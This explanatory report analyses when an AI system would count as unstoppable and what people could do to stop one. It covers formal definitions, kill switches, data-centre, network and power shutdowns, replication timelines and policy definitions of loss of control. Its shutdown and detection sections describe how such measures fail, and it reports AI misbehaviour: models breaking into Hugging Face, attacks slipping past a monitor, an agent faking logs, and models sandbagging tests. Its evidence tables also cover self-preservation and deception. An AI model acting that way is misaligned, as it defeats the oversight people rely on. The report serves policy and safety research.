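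The third limit is the probability of success. *Strategic Abilities of Forgetful Agents in Stochastic Environments* (2023) uses formulas to express that a group can enforce a result with at least a given probability, such as 90%. Such a threshold resolves the data-centre example, because ten raids would easily meet it. The strict reading also needs a figure, since "would still fail" could mean that people would certainly fail or only that they probably would. If both readings use the same figure, any system that is unstoppable on the strict reading is also unstoppable on the feasible-effort reading, because limits on cost and time only remove options.

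The hardest rule to choose may be which other AI systems people can use. People without any tools could not stop a lorry, so the condition must let them use some. But if they may use any AI, they could stop one system by releasing another that they could not stop, which would hardly count as keeping control. A sensible rule is that people may use an AI system only if they could stop that system too. This rule still has a problem if they can stop system A only with the help of system B, and system B only with the help of system A. Both would seem stoppable, although people could lose control of both at once. To avoid this, the rule should also require that people can stop at least one of the two without help from the other.

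An assessor also has to decide whether "realistically" takes political disagreement into account. If a feasible effort is one that governments might agree to, then anything that enough powerful people want to keep is unstoppable. It seems better to keep assuming, on both readings, that everyone agrees to stop the system, and to limit only what people can do after they agree. Otherwise, whether a system counts as unstoppable would depend as much on human disagreement as on the system itself.

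*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that control comes in degrees and depends on who has it and over what. On this account, people might be unable to stop an AI system but still control many of the things they care about, such as a reliable supply of food. This fits Critch and Krueger's remark that humanity might still direct a prepotent system's impact. Treating control as a matter of degree probably better describes how people would experience such a world, but it loses the sharp threshold that makes prepotence useful as a warning.

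### Four examples

The table below applies both readings to four examples. For the feasible-effort reading, the illustrative limits are ten years, at least a 90% chance of success, and no more deaths than the Second World War caused. The first two examples are not AI systems that might be prepotent, but they help test the unstoppability condition because people already know a lot about them.

| Example | Strict reading | Feasible-effort reading |
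|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuel use | Stoppable. Everyone could leave the fuel in the ground from tomorrow. | Doubtful within ten years, and much easier within fifty. |
| The internet | Stoppable. People could switch off the equipment and cut the cables. | Probably stoppable within ten years, but not within a week. |
| A fast self-copying program | Stoppable if people control the electricity supply and can clear every copy before they restart the machines. | Stoppable in the first few hours, and perhaps not afterwards. |
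| A system that could resist shutdown but would comply | Depends on whether its compliance counts as a human ability. | The same, although stopping it would cost almost nothing if it complied. |

Fossil fuels show how much it matters to assume that everyone agrees. People often say that "we" can mitigate climate change, and *Joint abilities* observes that philosophers have given surprisingly little attention to what such claims mean. On the strict reading, humanity clearly could end fossil fuel use, because if everyone agreed to stop, nobody would dig the fuel up. But stopping immediately would leave billions of people without heating or food deliveries, so on the feasible-effort reading, the answer depends on how quickly they could build replacements. Stopping also would not by itself reverse the impact, because much of the carbon dioxide already released would stay in the air for centuries.

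Critch and Krueger give the internet as an example of a machine with no owner, which is "not so easy to shut down by legitimate means". If everyone who owned a cable or a router agreed to shut it down, doing so would be legitimate but still disruptive, because hospitals, banks and food suppliers rely on the internet and would need years to replace it. People's dependence on a system can therefore make it very hard to stop, even if it doesn't resist.

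The self-copying program is the closest to the scenarios that worry Critch and Krueger. They compare fast replication to a virus, which can kill a large animal without being more intelligent, because it only has to overwhelm or get around the immune system. But the program in the table needs computers, which need electricity that people generate. While that is true, people could in principle turn everything off. To be unstoppable on the strict reading, the program would probably need its own machines and power supply, or some way to keep people from reaching theirs.

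The strict reading therefore gives a very late warning, because by the time a system met it, people might already have been unable for years to stop the system without unbearable losses. The feasible-effort reading gives an earlier warning, but two honest assessors with different limits could reach opposite conclusions. For decisions about what to build, the feasible-effort reading seems clearly better, provided that assessors state their limits. People could then debate a claim such as "this system could not be stopped within a month with fewer than a million deaths," even though it is clumsy.

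### Could resist, but would comply

The last example in the table raises a different problem. In it, an AI system runs most of the world's industry and could defeat any attempt to shut it down, but would stop at once if people asked. Whether it is prepotent depends on the difference between an ability and a disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives fragility as an example of a disposition, since a fragile glass is disposed to break when struck. The system has the ability to resist being shut down, but it is disposed to comply when people ask it to stop.

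In the ATL reconstruction, humanity cannot stop this system, because a strategy has to work whatever the system does, and the system could refuse to stop. Humanity also cannot force it to continue, because it could shut itself down. In *Beyond Ability*, Wang (2026) says a group has "full inability" over a matter if it can force neither a result nor its opposite. The system has full control over whether it stops, and Wang proves that if one side has full control, the other side has full inability.

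Another extension of ATL, introduced in *A Logic for Strategic Reasoning* (van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge, 2005), gives the opposite answer. It can express what would be true if a player committed to a particular strategy. In the paper's example, three agents can load, unload, fuel or fly a rocket between London and Paris. Two of them cannot guarantee that a cargo will reach Paris, because the third could interfere, but they can if the third commits to doing nothing. In the same way, humanity cannot stop the AI system, but it could if the system were committed to complying.

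The two answers describe the same system, so the choice between them depends on what the definition means. Its wording supports counting dispositions, at least to some extent, because the impact condition concerns how a system's deployment *would* transform the Earth, which depends on what the system would do as well as what it could do. Ordinary usage supports this too. People say that a passenger can stop a taxi by asking the driver, even if the driver is stronger.

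But a passenger's confidence in the driver rests on long experience of taxi drivers. Van der Hoek and colleagues treat commitments as irrevocable, and their method deletes from the model every future in which the agent breaks its commitment, though those futures remain possible in the real world. Further training might change the system's disposition, or a thief might alter it. A system might also comply in every test and refuse when it mattered. In *A Logic of Inability*, Wang similarly says that people trust a containment mechanism because the system inside is *unable* to get around it, and that a disposition to stay inside is weaker assurance.

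It is probably best to treat prepotence as depending on both a system's ability to resist being stopped and its disposition to do so, and to count compliance only if there is strong evidence that it would last. A system that could not resist is not prepotent, while one that could and would resist is prepotent if its impact is large enough. If a system could resist but would comply, an assessor should report its ability and disposition separately, because a single software update could remove the disposition to comply without changing the ability to resist.

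A system could become prepotent without itself changing. Suppose it would shut down only on its owner's order. If everyone agreed to stop it, the owner would give the order, so humanity could stop it. If the owner died without passing on that authority, humanity could no longer stop it.

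## What could people do to stop an AI system, and at what cost?

To apply the feasible-effort reading of "unstoppable" to a real system, an assessor needs to know what people could do to stop it and what they would lose by doing so. They could withdraw access to the system, shut the data centres it runs in, cut the networks it uses, or cut its electricity, roughly in order of increasing loss. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) arranges a similar set of American measures as a ladder from monitoring to disconnection from the electrical grid.

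### Withdrawing access

The company that runs a model can stop serving it, close a customer's account, or cancel the passwords and digital keys of an AI agent (a system that uses other software to carry out tasks by itself). These measures work almost at once, and the company doesn't need a court's permission to take them. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product that lets an operator halt anything from a single request to a whole company's account.

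Noticing the problem can take much longer. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity when an AI monitor raises an alarm, unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

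Monitoring can also miss attacks. Axios reports that of 40 simulated attacks, 20 got past Anthropic's monitoring in all ten trials, and the monitoring caught only eight every time. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the results do not show how often its monitoring fails in ordinary use, but a system trying to escape would also choose its methods carefully.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill with sponsors from both parties, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order the shutdown of an AI system. The Secretary could do this if a system had hidden a capability from a monitor, interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down, or unintentionally caused at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would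 stay in force in the meantime.

Withdrawing access works only on copies the company controls, which is its main weakness. The bill covers companies that earned at least $500 million from the AI system in the previous year and exempts personal and academic use, so it also wouldn't cover somebody running a downloaded model at home.

The people harmed by shutting down an AI system would mostly be its customers. The harm could range from inconveniencing a few programmers to leaving a hospital without its records system. The bill therefore requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to be able to switch users to a backup or an earlier version.

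### Shutting data centres

Colgan and colleagues describe a case in which withdrawing access would fail. A medium-sized firm licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial hacking work, and runs it on rented machines in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent gets into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, while sending the firm false activity logs. The model's original developer has no control over the adapted version, and nobody has a complete list of the agent's passwords. But the data centre has a physical address, and its operator could turn the machines off.

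A willing operator could shut down an AI system quickly. If the operator refused or nobody could reach them, a court could order the shutdown, but that would take time. British MPs have proposed a more direct route, an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let the government close data centres if an AI system posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reported that Lord Clement-Jones made a similar proposal in the House of Lords. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to advance plans for an emergency shutdown of advanced models, according to China Daily's *California governor calls for 'kill switch' for AI models* (2026). Further proposals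 followed in California and Congress in November, but none was law on 23 November, when Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* discussed them.

Closing a data centre does not stop copies of the system running elsewhere. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so, as Colgan and colleagues point out, the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than those that could have produced it. If the system can move to new machines faster than officials can find it and issue an order, they are unlikely to catch it by closing data centres. Closing a shared building would also cut off every other business with machines inside.

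### Cutting networks

Disconnecting even one data centre from the internet could be hard, because many private companies may own the connections into it, and missing one connection could leave the system online. Colgan and colleagues add that the American laws that officials might use to force these companies to act are untested, ill-suited, or both.

If copies of an AI system had spread around the world, governments might consider shutting down the whole internet. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) assesses whether the United States could do this alone and at short notice by any of three methods.

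- **Routing.** Networks use a system called the border gateway protocol to tell each other which addresses they can reach. If the largest providers all withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of these providers are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI system might set up new routes through smaller networks.
- **Names.** The domain name system turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States. Because other computers store copies of the records, most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI system could also use the numerical addresses directly.
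- **Cables and exchanges.** Crews could disconnect the buildings where networks exchange traffic and the places where undersea cables come ashore. There are more than 1,500 exchanges by one count, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Targeting the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would carry some of the rest.

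These methods would also disrupt power stations, emergency services and armies. They would slow the system's spread and make it harder for copies to work together, but they would not delete any copies, and people would have to organise the clean-up without the internet.

### Cutting power

No computer runs without electricity, but Colgan and colleagues conclude that if an AI system escaped its operator's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut its power fast enough. Officials would have to find the machines and then get a utility or grid operator to act under laws written for other purposes. Many data centres also have backup power, which kept them running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events.

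For a moderately dangerous system in a known place, Colgan and colleagues call cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop" and think a court order is the more realistic way to force a shutdown. In a civilisational emergency, officials might ignore the legal obstacles to cutting power, but backup generators would still run. Cutting power to a whole region would also cut off its homes and hospitals, and would not stop copies of the system in other countries.

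### Nuclear weapons and hunter programs

Vermeer also examines two more extreme options. The first is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. The field from one explosion would exceed 75% of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and a tenth of the world's land about 150. Even then, the AI system's computers might survive, because a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the explosions for the start of a war. The explosions might also hurt people more than the AI system if people lost their power grid while the system had shielded robots or backups.

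The second option is to release other AI programs. Some, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power that the rogue system needed. Others would hunt down and delete its copies. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other options, but they are highly speculative. A hunter program restricted enough to stay under control might be too restricted to defeat the rogue system, although its makers could give it whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to take whatever computers it could find.

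Vermeer treats a kill switch in the digital vermin as optional because the rogue system might find it and use it. Without a kill switch, though, people might only replace one unstoppable system with another.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, that governments need to coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing one is therefore the top priority. This does not show that such a system would meet the unstoppability condition, because Vermeer considers what one country could do on short notice and deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to individual data centres. If everyone agreed to stop the system, as the condition supposes, foreign internet providers would cooperate and nobody would mistake the pulses for an attack. The remaining obstacles would be physical, such as the number of cables,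 the shielding of buildings, and the harm to everyone who depends on the same equipment.

### Finding out in time

People can agree to stop a system only after they know it needs stopping. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, an earlier RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found that governments and companies had no shared view of which warning signs matter most and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. It recommends common criteria for detection, regular drills, and containment measures that companies can use quickly. It also warns that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it.

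Exercises suggest that identifying the cause of an attack could use up valuable time. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants played senior American officials facing a global cyberattack. RAND didn't tell them until the second round, set about a week later, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's computers. Working out who or what was behind the attack emerged as one of the main needs. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, has run two exercises with companies and foreign partners, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. These gave useful practice in working together on AI security incidents, but that is a much smaller task than shutting down a system that has spread worldwide.

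A week matters even if a program copies itself much more slowly than the hourly doubling considered earlier. As an illustration, suppose that a program starts as a single copy and doubles every day, and that defenders can delete 10,000 copies a day, working around the clock. If N is the number of copies, the program adds about 0.693 × N copies a day, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Growth and deletion balance when:

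0.693 × N = 10,000, so N ≈ 14,400

The defenders win only if there are fewer than 14,400 copies when they start, because above that number the program grows faster than they can delete it. (The threshold would be 10,000 if they deleted each day's 10,000 copies in one batch at the end of the day.) Left alone, a single copy becomes 14,400 in just under 14 days.

The outcome changes sharply around that date. If the defenders start after 13 days, they face 8,192 copies and delete them all in about 29 hours. If they start after 14 days, they face 16,384, and a week later there are about 265,000, even though the defenders have deleted 10,000 a day.

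| Days before defenders start | Copies by then | Deletions a day needed to halt growth |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | 89 |
| 14 | 16,384 | about 11,400 |
| 21 | about 2.1 million | about 1.5 million |
| 28 | about 268 million | about 186 million |

Each day of delay doubles the effort required, so being able to delete more copies adds little time. If the defenders could delete 100,000 copies a day instead of 10,000, their deadline would move from day 14 to day 17. Slowing the copying helps much more. If the program doubled only every two days, defenders who could delete 10,000 copies a day would have almost 30 days. This is the best argument for cutting networks, even though it doesn't delete any copies.

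The Hugging Face incident gives some idea of how long it might take to identify an AI system publicly as the source of an attack. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, date the attack to 11 July 2026 and OpenAI's announcement that its models were responsible to 21 July. A program that doubled daily would have multiplied about a thousandfold in those ten days. But OpenAI may have known before then, and the incident was a break-in, not a case of runaway copying.

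The 14-day figure is not a forecast. Growth would not stay so regular, and deletion would probably slow down because defenders would delete the easiest copies to find first.

### Dependence

A system can also become harder to stop because people come to need it. Suppose a country starts using an AI system to plan its food deliveries. In the first year, the human planners are still employed and can take over by the next morning if something goes wrong. Ten years later, most of them have retired, the old software no longer runs, and the warehouses have been rearranged to suit the AI system. Rebuilding a human-run service would now take three months, but the country's shops and warehouses hold only three weeks of food.

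People can come to depend on an AI system so heavily that turning it off in its first year would cause a day of disruption, but turning it off in its tenth would cause a famine. This can happen even if the system gains no new ability in that time and doesn't resist being turned off. Such a system becomes unstoppable in practice when replacing it would take longer than people could manage without it.

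Universal agreement to turn the system off does not solve this problem, because people would still need to eat. Dependence makes a system unstoppable only on the feasible-effort reading, since such harm doesn't count on the strict reading. Dependence also makes it very hard to see when a system becomes prepotent. If the system's impact is large enough, a deployment event takes place at some point in those ten years, but no engineer releases anything that day, and the trigger might be the retirement of the last person who knew the old routes.

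Each step towards dependence can be sensible. A company that keeps a second team of planners pays for people it hardly ever uses, and a competitor without one can charge less. Managers who would have to order a shutdown also know how much they would lose by it. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* asks whether anyone would press a working off switch. Its example is the OpenAI board's firing of the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board had to take him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The case shows how quickly people with a lot to lose can overturn a decision that the board had every right to make, although the dispute was about a person and not a dangerous machine.

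People can reduce their dependence on an AI system, though not its head start in copying. Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes that plans for loss of control should include containing the system, neutralising the threat, and "resilience", which means preparing infrastructure and institutions in advance. In the food example, the country could store four months of supplies, or have the planners run deliveries by hand one week a year. Either would be expensive and would probably look wasteful until it was needed.

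### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, a treaty that protects the ozone layer, is probably the best example of people stopping a dangerous global process by agreement. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and governments signed the treaty in 1987. The treaty at first aimed to halve the use of CFCs. Later amendments required richer countries to phase them out by 1996 and gave poorer countries until 2010, along with money to help. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the treaty, and the world has phased out about 99% of the substances it bans.

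This is strong evidence that rival governments will sometimes give up a useful and profitable technology. It also shows how to deal with dependence. People could keep using refrigerators because chemical companies developed other gases to put in them. A government that wanted to be able to stop an AI system could likewise insist on a tested replacement.

It also helped the ozone treaty that a fairly small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, because governments knew whom to regulate. Advanced AI chips also come from very few companies. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that would run only with a valid licence. Officials could then stop an AI system by revoking the licences for its chips. This would require cooperation among the countries with access to such chips, much as the ozone treaty did, and the licensing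 technology would have to withstand determined attempts to get around it.

The comparison is much weaker once a system is already spreading. Richer countries took 22 years to go from the first warning to their deadline for ending CFC production, while the defenders in the illustration above have two weeks. CFCs also can't copy themselves or avoid detection. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. They could do this because the gas drifts through the atmosphere to monitoring stations, but a program running on ordinary servers leaves no such trail.

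Even the successful ban on CFCs mainly stopped further damage. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover to its 1980 condition only around 2066. People need only keep the ban in place for this to happen, because natural processes make new ozone as the old gases break down. An AI system that had taken over the world's factories would probably not break down on its own, so people would have to undo its effects themselves.

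## How do laws, reports and tests treat irreversible loss of control?

Governments and their advisers write about "loss of control" rather than prepotence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reviews the evidence on AI risks for policymakers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sets out which safety problems researchers should work on first. The European Union's Code of Practice describes how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law in 2025, and a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy assess how likely a loss of control is. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the testing organisation Apollo Research, discusses the Code of Practice, SB 53,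 the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, and earlier editions of the Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus.

### Must control be impossible to regain?

| Document | What counts as loss of control | Must control be impossible to regain? |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | AI operates outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible" | No, but it must at least be extremely costly |
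| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | AI operates outside human control, "with no clear path to regaining control" | No, but nobody can see how to do it |
| EU Code of Practice | People lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | No |
| SB 53 | One of the "critical safety incidents" that developers must identify, respond to and report | Apparently not, since somebody must be able to respond |
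| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | AI disobeys its instructions, exceeds its intended scope, subverts a shutdown mechanism, or does one of several similar things | No |

None of the five requires that control be impossible to regain, so all are looser than the strict reading of the unstoppability condition, which requires that all of humanity would fail to stop the system. The International AI Safety Report comes closest. Its 2025 edition referred to "no clear path to regaining control", and its new wording closely matches the two readings of "unstoppable". A system is unstoppable on the strict reading if control is impossible to regain. It is probably unstoppable on the feasible-effort reading, which counts only efforts that people could bear, if control is "extremely costly" to regain. But the definition gives no figure for "extremely costly", so assessors would still have to choose their own limits.

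*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its classification of emergencies on the same distinction. This is sensible, because responders can prepare to regain control at great cost, but they can only try to prevent a loss that is impossible to reverse. The paper adds that an irreversible loss need not end in extinction, and might instead leave humanity alive but completely marginalised, with no prospect of change. This is a good description of what a non-lethal prepotent AI would do.

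The Singapore phrase "no clear path" describes what people know rather than what they can do. If nobody had a system's shutdown code, there would be no clear path to regaining control, but somebody might find the code a year later. The 2025 edition gave AGI as its example of an advanced system. The 2026 edition leaves AGI out, which brings the definition a little closer to prepotence, because a prepotent system need not have general intelligence. The 2026 edition also includes cases in which people passively hand over control, for example by coming to rely on AI for important decisions. The International AI Safety Report mostly covers those cases under a different heading. The definition of prepotence includes them too, because it does not depend on how people lost the ability to stop a system.

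The EU Code is much broader. If a programmer's AI assistant deletes a database against instructions, the programmer has failed to direct it reliably, even if restoring a backup takes only an hour. Stix and colleagues discuss a real case of this kind and argue that the Code's drafters did not mean to include it, because the Code classes loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must have a significant impact on the EU market. They are probably right, but this requirement limits only the size of the event, so a large loss of control that lasted a week could still qualify. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Code's list of possible causes, which includes deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a system's goals, but not permanence.

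The Hawley-Blumenthal definition is even broader. Read literally, it covers a chatbot that answers in French when asked for German, because it has behaved contrary to its instructions. Only the last item on the bill's list mentions harm to humanity.

Legislators have a good reason not to limit incident-reporting laws to irreversible losses of control. A report helps only if someone can still act on it, so a law with that limit would be close to useless. A law against *building* certain systems could use a stricter definition, because it would apply before any control was lost.

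More importantly for prepotence, these definitions mostly concern control of an AI system, while Critch and Krueger's definition concerns the system's impact. If an AI system released an organism that spread across the oceans, its owners could still switch the system off, and so keep control in the EU Code's sense, but the organism would go on spreading. Stix and colleagues quote one definition that avoids this problem, from the Gladstone Action Plan, a 2024 policy proposal. It describes an AI system so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". This is very nearly the unstoppability condition, but it sets no minimum size for the impact.

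### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to learn what researchers have in mind when they describe a loss of control in detail. They found 40 scenarios that could reasonably fit at least one of four official definitions, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. Four of these 12 ended in human extinction, two were engineered pandemics, and two were failures of critical infrastructure. The others were a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of human manipulation.

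They plotted the 12 scenarios on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both preventing the AI system from doing more damage and halting any harmful process it has already started. Economic cost stands in for both, on a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

An event that costs one dollar scores 0, and one that costs $550 trillion, the figure for the worst scenarios, scores 100. Each tenfold increase in cost adds about seven points, so the most serious events get similar scores. A disaster half as costly as the worst scenarios still scores 98.

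Stix and colleagues then divided the graph into three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is easy to contain. Its upper limit is a cost of about $1.4 billion, which they took from a threshold that American officials set in 2011 for nationally significant cyberattacks and adjusted for inflation. The deleted database belongs here. None of the 12 scenarios does, and the authors do not regard deviation as true loss of control.
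- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, but people can eventually contain it, perhaps at great cost. Eight scenarios fall here. In one of them, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People finally take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible. The four extinction scenarios fall here.

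The graph has a serious weakness because Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both axes. Every scenario therefore has the same score for severity as for persistence, and all 12 lie on a straight line. The graph has no place for a terrible event that people could stop quickly, or for a mild one that they could never stop. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that severity and persistence can differ, and invite others to find better measures.

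Prepotence has no fixed level of severity. Misaligned prepotent AI, which would make human survival impossible, belongs in the strict category. But a prepotent AI under which everyone lived comfortably would fit neither category. It would not be bounded, because people could not contain it, and it would not be strict, because the harm would be far from maximal. Stix and colleagues deliberately leave out good outcomes, and they leave out human disempowerment because they consider it too uncertain. These limits are reasonable for a study of disasters, but they exclude most cases in which a prepotent AI does not cause extinction.

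A permanent worldwide dictatorship is harder to classify. Stix and colleagues use existential catastrophe as the lower edge of the strict category, and that includes the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so a dictatorship that could never end might well qualify. But if farms and factories ran much as before, its estimated economic cost could be small, and the formula would put it near the bottom of the graph.

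Persistence is also narrower than unstoppability. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of falling dominoes partway, without standing the fallen ones back up. So persistence covers stopping a process but not reversing its effects. A system that did all its damage in one afternoon and then shut itself down would leave nothing to interrupt but could still be prepotent.

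### Control as setting and achieving goals

Chin and colleagues object that people who write about loss of control rarely explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they list four requirements. People must be able to set and change goals. They need a working cycle of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. They need enough capacity, or "requisite variety", to deal with whatever gets in the way. And the goals of the different groups involved must not conflict too much.

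This list can help identify why people might fail to stop an AI system. If a program is spreading through the world's computers, officials may not have noticed most of the copies, may be unable to delete them quickly enough, or may be unable to act because two governments want different things. Critch and Krueger's assumption that everyone suddenly agrees removes the conflict between governments, but it doesn't help officials find the copies or delete them faster.

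Chin and colleagues also point out that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. If thousands of trading programs made prices swing so wildly that nobody could plan a pension, savers would lose some control of their lives, although no program had taken charge. Chin and colleagues think this sort of loss requires nothing like superintelligence and has been possible for a long time.

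In Chin and colleagues' terms, prepotence concerns one goal, humanity's goal of ending a transformation. But their definition covers only goals that are "plausibly attainable", and if a system really is unstoppable, stopping it is not an attainable goal. People who had given up on stopping it, and who wanted only what the system allowed them to have, might reliably achieve all their goals, yet it would be strange to call them fully in control. Chin and colleagues count losing the ability to set goals in one area of life as a partial loss of control, so they could reply that these people had suffered one. Even so, it seems safer to ask directly whether people could stop the system than to infer the answer from how well they are getting what they want.

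### Could developers recognise prepotence in time?

To avoid releasing a prepotent system, a company would have to know that it had one. Critch and Krueger call cases where it does not know "unrecognized prepotence" and describe two forms.

In one form, the system is already prepotent when its developers release it. In the other, it becomes prepotent after release and takes them by surprise, which can happen even if they study it carefully.

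Both forms are especially dangerous because developers who misjudge a system's power will have planned their safety measures for a weaker one. Critch and Krueger therefore expect a system with unrecognised prepotence to be more likely than others to turn out lethal.

A system's abilities may be hidden from the people who test it, even without any intention to deceive. Suppose a company trains 1,000 versions of a model. Of these, 100 have a dangerous ability, but 10 of those 100 do not show it under test. The company discards the 90 versions in which it finds the ability and keeps the other 910. This selects for concealment, because the only remaining versions with the ability are the 10 that did not show it. The company could run the same test again and find nothing.

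Abilities can also stay hidden because a system reasons about its situation, and there is now some evidence that this happens. The International AI Safety Report finds that models regularly identify test questions as tests. In some experiments, they scored lower on tests of ability after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. The Singapore Consensus reports that when Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model stated so often that it was being tested that Apollo concluded its tests could not reliably show whether the model was aligned.

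Tests can show that a model has a harmful ability, but passing them is much weaker evidence that it lacks one. The Singapore Consensus concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability, and that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a system might do.

Stix and colleagues suggest concentrating on factors outside the model. Researchers have not agreed which abilities would be enough for a loss of control, or at what level, but anyone can list what a system has access to without relying on the model to reveal its abilities. Stix and colleagues group these factors into the setting in which people use the system, the resources and tools it can reach, and what it has permission to do with them. A model that can only send text to one user is much easier to stop than the same model with a bank account, a thousand servers and authority to hire people.

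They define a "state of vulnerability" as one in which AI systems have, or could acquire, everything they would need to cause a loss of control. Only a trigger would then be needed, which might be misaligned goals or an ordinary malfunction. This is similar to a system that could resist being shut down but would comply, because in both cases people are safe only as long as the system's behaviour doesn't change.

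The access list would miss some cases of unrecognised prepotence, though, because a list that was accurate on the day of release could be badly wrong a month later. In Critch and Krueger's example of Group A and Group B, a system that was already running gained its missing ability from an algorithm someone else had published. Stix and colleagues also warn that future systems might manipulate users into granting them more access.

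### What researchers have found so far

The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable a loss of control. It also found that experts disagree greatly about how likely such a loss is. Some consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention given how severe the consequences could be.

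The most systematic look at the underlying experiments comes from Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They examined 19 studies of eight properties that researchers think an AI system would need in order to escape human control. Some studies bear on more than one property, so there were 25 assessments in all. Three of the authors rated each one separately on three questions and settled disagreements by majority vote:

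- Construct validity: did the study measure the property it was supposed to measure?
- Content validity: did it cover all the important aspects of that property?
- External validity: would the result hold outside the experiment?

The possible ratings were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient". If a study was rated "insufficient" on any question, Uuk and colleagues called its evidence speculative. If most of its ratings were "proceed with caution", they called the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on the result. If two or more were "reasonable", they called the property highly plausible or highly implausible. They then combined the studies of each property into a single verdict.

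| Property | Meaning | Assessments for | Assessments against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting without a person's direction | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 1 | 1 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing an unintended goal that produced good results in training | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
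| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in the way its makers score it | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting being shut down | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Causing false beliefs in pursuit of some other end | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues summarise the overall evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, and they stress that it is not a probability. They do not calculate it from the eight verdicts, because nobody knows whether a system with all eight properties would escape control.

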